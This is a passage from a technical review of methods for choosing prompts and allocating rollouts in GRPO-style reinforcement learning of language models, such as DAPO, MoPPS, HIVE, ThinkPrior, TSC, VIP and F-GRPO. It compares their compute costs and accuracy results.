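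Skipping the update for a group that gives no training signal therefore saves little compute, because the program has already generated the answers. To save more, the program must predict which prompts will produce such groups before it generates answers to them. These predictions can be fairly inaccurate and still help, since the rollouts that training needs anyway will reveal the mistakes.

### Filtering after generation

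*DAPO* (2025), from a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced dynamic sampling. This method generates a group of answers to each prompt in a random batch, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong, and repeats this with new prompts until the batch is full. With a 32-billion-parameter model, adding this step raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 42% to 50%, the largest gain from any of the team's five changes to GRPO. However, the published scores don't account for the extra answers generated.

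If half of the groups give no training signal, dynamic sampling generates about twice as many rollouts per update as uniform sampling. It gets no more useful groups from a given number of rollouts, so the natural baseline is uniform sampling with twice as many prompts per update. For this comparison, *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* reports that DAPO reached 42.5% on held-out problems with 137 rollouts per update, and uniform sampling reached 41.4% with 128. Single runs in that study varied by about 0.8 points, so the difference could be partly due to chance.

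The *DAPO* paper argues that the extra generation need not slow training, because all the machines wait for the longest answers anyway. That may be true when there is spare capacity, but in Wu and colleagues' tests, methods that generated fewer rollouts finished much sooner.

*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports that dynamic sampling required more computation without improving accuracy. It attributes this to the filter, which it says can remove the correct answers to a prompt and leave the wrong ones. But DAPO keeps or discards all the answers to a prompt as a group, so either the explanation is wrong or the experiment used a different filtering rule.

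### Predicting from earlier results

GRESO, a method from 2025, skips some prompts before generating answers to them. A prompt gives no training signal when all its sampled answers receive the same reward. The more times in a row this has happened, the more likely GRESO is to skip the prompt. The chance of trying it never falls to zero, because a prompt that was too hard earlier may have become solvable.

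*Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes MoPPS, a method that keeps a probability distribution over each prompt's pass rate. If a prompt starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, and the model then solves it in three of eight attempts, the estimated pass rate is 4/10, with a wide spread. For each update, the program draws a random value from every candidate's distribution and picks the prompts whose values are closest to a target near 0.5. The random draws give prompts with uncertain pass rates a chance to be tried.

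Qu and colleagues report that MoPPS trained 1.8 times faster than uniform sampling on Countdown, a number puzzle, and performed about as well as dynamic sampling while using 21% as many rollouts. MoPPS generates no extra rollouts to choose its prompts, so reducing the number of training steps reduces compute by nearly the same proportion, which is rarely true of the supervised methods.

Predictions of difficulty from earlier results need the same prompts to come up repeatedly, and they lag behind the model, which keeps changing after each result. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the prediction error that includes a term proportional to the learning rate, which more data can't remove. They train a small additional network to predict difficulty after the next update instead of before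 it. If the network captures the recent trend, the error from this lag shrinks to a term proportional to the square of the learning rate.

Wu and colleagues' method, HIVE, rechecks the predictions using the current model. It first selects candidate prompts using their past rewards and the model's past uncertainty while answering them. It then runs a forward pass on the text of each candidate, without generating an answer, and measures how uncertain the model is about the prompt's words. HIVE generates answers only for the half with the higher uncertainty. This check took 0.82 seconds per update, less than 0.4% of the total time. Uncertainty about the prompt is an indirect measure of difficulty, since a strangely worded problem isn't necessarily hard. Wu and colleagues' proof that the check ranks prompts correctly assumes that uncertainty about the prompt is closely related to uncertainty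 about the answer.

The table shows total training time in hours and average accuracy in percent over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Hours: dynamic sampling, GRESO, HIVE | Accuracy: dynamic sampling, GRESO, HIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 94, 64, 60 | 48.4, 48.1, 48.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 84, 63, 60 | 60.9, 59.4, 60.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 176, 90, 80 | 34.1, 33.9, 34.4 |
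| Qwen3-4B | 102, 63, 60 | 54.1, 54.2, 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 198, 112, 86 | 57.8, 58.6, 59.7 |

GRESO took 25% to 49% less time than dynamic sampling. HIVE took 5% to 11% less time than GRESO on four of the models and 24% less on the largest, so most of the time saved comes from the reward history. Accuracy hardly changed. HIVE's 1.9-point lead over dynamic sampling on the largest model comes almost entirely from one benchmark, MATH500, where HIVE scored 93.0% and dynamic sampling scored 82.9%.

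These results don't include uniform sampling. If about half of the groups gave no training signal, as in other tests, a uniform run with the same number of updates would also have generated about half as many rollouts as dynamic sampling. HIVE's speedup of up to 2.3 times is relative to dynamic sampling, so its speedup over GRPO with uniform sampling could be much smaller.

Wu and colleagues also tested a fixed filter, which removed prompts once before training. Training with this filter used as many rollouts as GRESO, but the largest model scored 7.0 points lower and Llama scored 9.4 points lower. In runs with millions of rollouts, the set of useful prompts evidently changes too much for a single measurement to be enough.

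### Starting with another model's results

Methods that rely on past results have no data on the prompts at the start of training. ThinkPrior gets its initial estimates from a smaller model instead of from rollouts of the model being trained. In the main experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model answered each of 250 problems 16 times. ThinkPrior gave these results the weight of only about four observations, because the two models differ in ability, and then updated the estimates during training.

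ThinkPrior ranks prompts by the expected chance of a useful group, averaged over the uncertainty in the pass rate. With eight rollouts, a prompt known to have a 50% pass rate has a 99% chance of producing one. If the 50% is an estimate, based on the small model solving the problem in half of its attempts, the expected chance drops to 89% because the true pass rate could be near 0% or 100%. The ranking therefore favours prompts whose difficulty is well known, whereas the random draws in MoPPS encourage trying unfamiliar ones.

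Sha and colleagues compared several methods in the same training program, using a 7-billion-parameter model and 60 updates. The results are averages of three runs.

| Method | Rollouts per update | Rollouts in silent groups, first 30 updates | Accuracy on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 64 | 749 | 54.5% |
| GRESO | 64 | 701 | 52.5% |
| MoPPS | 64 | 621 | 56.1% |
| ThinkPrior | 64 | 280 | 56.1% |
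| DAPO | 138 | 1,565 | 60.5% |
| ThinkPrior with DAPO | 123 | 541 | 60.5% |

ThinkPrior clearly reduced the number of silent groups early in training, but there is no clear evidence that it improved accuracy. In a larger comparison with 16 runs of each version, the initial estimates changed accuracy by 0.7 points, with a confidence interval from −2.2 to 3.5. That interval implies single runs varied by about 4 points, so the table can't be used to rank the methods that used 64 rollouts. The short run also put GRESO and MoPPS at a disadvantage, because each problem came up only about twice on average.

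Combining ThinkPrior with DAPO reduced the rollouts in a run by 10.6%, from 8,256 to 7,381. Rollouts in silent groups fell by 36%, but the program generated replacement groups in batches and often produced more useful groups than it needed. ThinkPrior also requires 4,000 answers from the smaller model. If the compute per answer is proportional to the number of parameters, the saving of 875 rollouts per run offsets those answers after about two runs.

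The initial ranking also placed some useful prompts too low. Of the 76 problems most likely to give useful groups, 21 started near the bottom because the smaller model solved them either every time or never. The program had tried at least 14 of these by the 30th update, so the low ranking delayed most of them but did not exclude them.

### Scoring partial rollouts

Another way to reduce the computation needed for scoring is to generate only the start of an answer. *Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (Jiang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) does this with LIFT, a method that selects a small set of prompts before training. For each token in the partial answer, LIFT computes the ratio of its probability with the question in the context to its probability without it. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these ratios, so it is high when the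 question strongly influences what the model writes. LIFT doesn't require a reference answer.

Long rollouts were especially wasteful here because 26% to 32% of the full answers did not finish within the length limit, and most of those unfinished answers had become repetitive. SHIFT, an earlier method that scores complete answers, used 3.7 to 9.1 times as many tokens for selection as LIFT.

The value of the selection itself is less clear. Across six settings, models trained on LIFT's prompts scored between 0.7 points lower and 1.3 points higher than models trained on random subsets of the same size. Every run had 270 updates, so the smaller set of prompts didn't shorten training. Choosing a random subset also takes no computation. LIFT doesn't measure the pass rate, so a prompt with a high LIFT score may not give a useful group.

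### One estimate for many prompts

*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* describes TSC, a method that sorts prompts into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. It uses bins because the average prompt came up at most 0.21 times in a run, so estimates for individual prompts would almost never improve. For each bin, TSC estimates how much rewards vary among attempts at the same prompt. To choose a prompt, it draws a random value from each bin's estimate and picks any prompt from the bin with the highest value. The uncertainty about unused bins grows over time, so TSC eventually tries them again.

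TSC and uniform sampling were each tested with ten ways of dividing the rollouts between prompts, with the learning rate tuned separately for each. The untrained model solved 37.5% of the held-out problems. In each method's best setting, training added 5.4 percentage points with TSC and 4.1 with uniform sampling. Averaged over all ten settings, TSC scored 0.64 points higher than uniform sampling, but it scored lower in three of them.

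TSC's average lead depends strongly on the learning rate. It was 0.26 points when both methods used a rate of 0.00001 and 1.31 points when both used 0.00002. A study that tested only one rate could have found almost no benefit, or twice the benefit found after tuning. The runs updated only a small set of added parameters, and doubling their number in one setting also changed the result, cutting TSC's lead from 2.0 points to 0.5.

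Uniform sampling reached 40.5% accuracy with 4,000 rollouts, while TSC needed 8,000. TSC needed fewer rollouts only at higher accuracies. It reached 42.3% with 16,000, an accuracy that uniform sampling didn't reach with 32,000.

The next table compares selection methods in one setting, with eight prompts per update and eight rollouts per prompt.

| Method | Rollouts per update | Silent groups used in training | Accuracy |
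|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 64 | 46% | 40.2% |
| Fixed filter | 64 | 18% | 41.2% |
| TSC | 64 | 11% | 42.3% |
| DAPO | 137 | 0% | 42.5% |

These figures exclude the 303,760 rollouts used to sort the prompts into bins, about 19 times as many as a TSC run of 250 updates uses in this setting. TSC generated about 18,300 fewer rollouts than DAPO over 250 updates, so it would take about 17 runs on the same prompts to save as many rollouts as the sorting used. For a single run, DAPO takes far less computation when sorting is included. A developer could reduce this difference by sorting only some of the prompts, since a run in this setting uses only 2,000 groups.

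TSC also helped on programming problems, where it matched uniform sampling's best accuracy with 63% of the rollouts. In the third task, financial research, each report could earn partial credit and only 1% of groups were silent. TSC still matched uniform sampling's final score with 45% of the rollouts. This result comes from one run per method and depends on stopping TSC early, because its score didn't improve after that point.

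Removing silent groups can't fully explain TSC's gains. Across the ten mathematics settings, the share of silent groups that TSC removed did not correlate with its lead in accuracy. The lead was larger when each update contained a wider mix of difficulties, but deliberately widening the mix helped much less than this pattern predicted.

### Dividing a budget among prompts

Nguyen and colleagues leave the choice of prompts random and vary the number of rollouts for each one. Their method, VIP, predicts pass rates from earlier results on similarly worded prompts and then divides a fixed budget so as to minimize the noise in the gradient. They use GRPO variants that don't divide by the standard deviation. For one of these, called RLOO, the noise from a prompt is proportional to

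p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

The best plan gives every prompt one rollout and divides the rest in proportion to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the prompt's pass rate, within an upper and a lower limit. If two prompts with pass rates of 50% and 10% share 18 rollouts, the first would get 11 and the second 7.

VIP treats p(1 − p), the variance of a prompt's pass/fail reward, as noise, while TSC and MoPPS treat it as signal and select prompts where it is high. Both approaches favour prompts of medium difficulty. When answers to a prompt vary, the training algorithm can compare correct answers with incorrect ones, but the gradient also depends more on which answers are sampled.

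VIP added about 1% to training time. With RLOO and a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it raised average accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 3.4% to 9.7% at the same rollout budget. The 3.4% baseline was weak, as equal allocation reached 7.9% with the other GRPO variant. VIP raised that to 9.2% but lowered accuracy on the 2025 contest from 7.6% to 6.1%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains ranged from 0 to 7 points. In one of those comparisons, doubling the budget under equal allocation lowered accuracy from 18.0% to 14.8%, which suggests that chance differences of several points are common in these tests.

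### The case for very hard prompts

Choosing prompts near a 50% pass rate could keep a model practising what it can already partly do. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises this objection to DAPO. With a fixed group size, hard prompts nearly always produce groups with no correct answers, so DAPO's filter discards them and training concentrates on a narrow band of medium prompts. *Reinforce-Ada* instead keeps generating answers to a prompt until it has enough correct and incorrect ones or reaches a limit. VIP, by contrast, gives the minimum number of rollouts to prompts it predicts the model will fail. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) keeps DAPO's filter but increases the advantage of rare correct answers on hard prompts, so that each one has more influence on training.

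The case for choosing hard prompts is strongest when the model can sometimes solve them. Getting a group with both correct and incorrect answers takes about three times as many rollouts at a pass rate of 5% as at 50%, and 13 times as many at 1%. The extra rollouts at 5% may be worthwhile if the prompt teaches the model something new. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* cites a run in which about 20% of the queries went from giving no training signal to giving one as the model improved, so permanently deleting prompts the model has never solved would remove some that could become useful later.

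There is less evidence that current methods extend what a model can solve. TSC made the model more reliable: it solved 15.1% of problems in all 16 attempts, compared with 14.2% under uniform sampling. But it solved 75.0% at least once, compared with 75.5% under uniform sampling. Both methods solved about 36 problems that the untrained model had never solved, but two runs of the same method differed by about 32 such problems, so much of this is due to chance.

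Preferring hard prompts didn't lower accuracy much either. The same study tested the selection rule from SPaCe, which favours groups of prompts with low rewards. More than half of its rollouts went to problems that the untrained model had never solved, yet its final accuracy was only 0.4 points below TSC's when both used the same groups of prompts.

### Losing rare correct solutions

Training can also make a model worse at finding unusual solutions. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate the chance that a group is useful but contains no example of a particular rare correct approach. If the model's overall pass rate is μ and the rare approach appears in a share τ of all answers, that chance is

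(1 − τ)ⁿ − (μ − τ)ⁿ − (1 − μ)ⁿ

Consider a prompt that a model answers correctly 50% of the time, with 5% of all its answers using a rare correct approach. The chance that a group of answers includes both correct and incorrect ones but misses the rare approach is 45% for groups of two, 66% for groups of eight and 19% for groups of 32. In groups of two, both answers often get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. Groups of 32 usually include the rare approach. Groups of eight often reinforce the common solutions without including the rare one, which can then become less likely even as overall accuracy rises.

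Real training showed a similar pattern. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 70.5% of problems at least once in 256 attempts, averaged over several mathematics benchmarks. After training, the figure was 75.0% with groups of two, 64.1% with groups of eight and 70.1% with groups of 32. Average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 10.9% to between 36% and 39% for all three group sizes.

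Plyusov and colleagues reduce this loss by multiplying each group's advantages by

(1 − share correct)^γ

The weighting multiplies each group's contribution by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the fraction of its answers that are correct. The focal loss that Lin and colleagues used in object detection has the same form. At γ = 0.5, the usual setting, a group with seven correct answers out of eight counts for 35% of its normal weight, and a group with one correct answer counts for 94%. With groups of eight, the weighting raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%, and accuracy on a single attempt from 37.3% to 38.6%, without extra rollouts.

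Most of the first improvement came from the smaller average update. When Plyusov and colleagues lowered the learning rate to match that update size instead of using the weights, the model solved 69.2% of the problems within 256 attempts each, though its single-attempt accuracy was 0.8 points lower than with the weights.

The tests with DAPO, which removes silent groups, don't support the idea that these groups protect rare solutions by leaving the model unchanged. With groups of eight, DAPO solved 69.3% of the problems within 256 attempts, 5.2 points more than ordinary GRPO, and adding the weights raised this to 72.5%. But DAPO also changes other parts of the algorithm, including a looser limit on how much an update can raise the probability of unlikely tokens, so the improvement may have little to do with how it chooses prompts.
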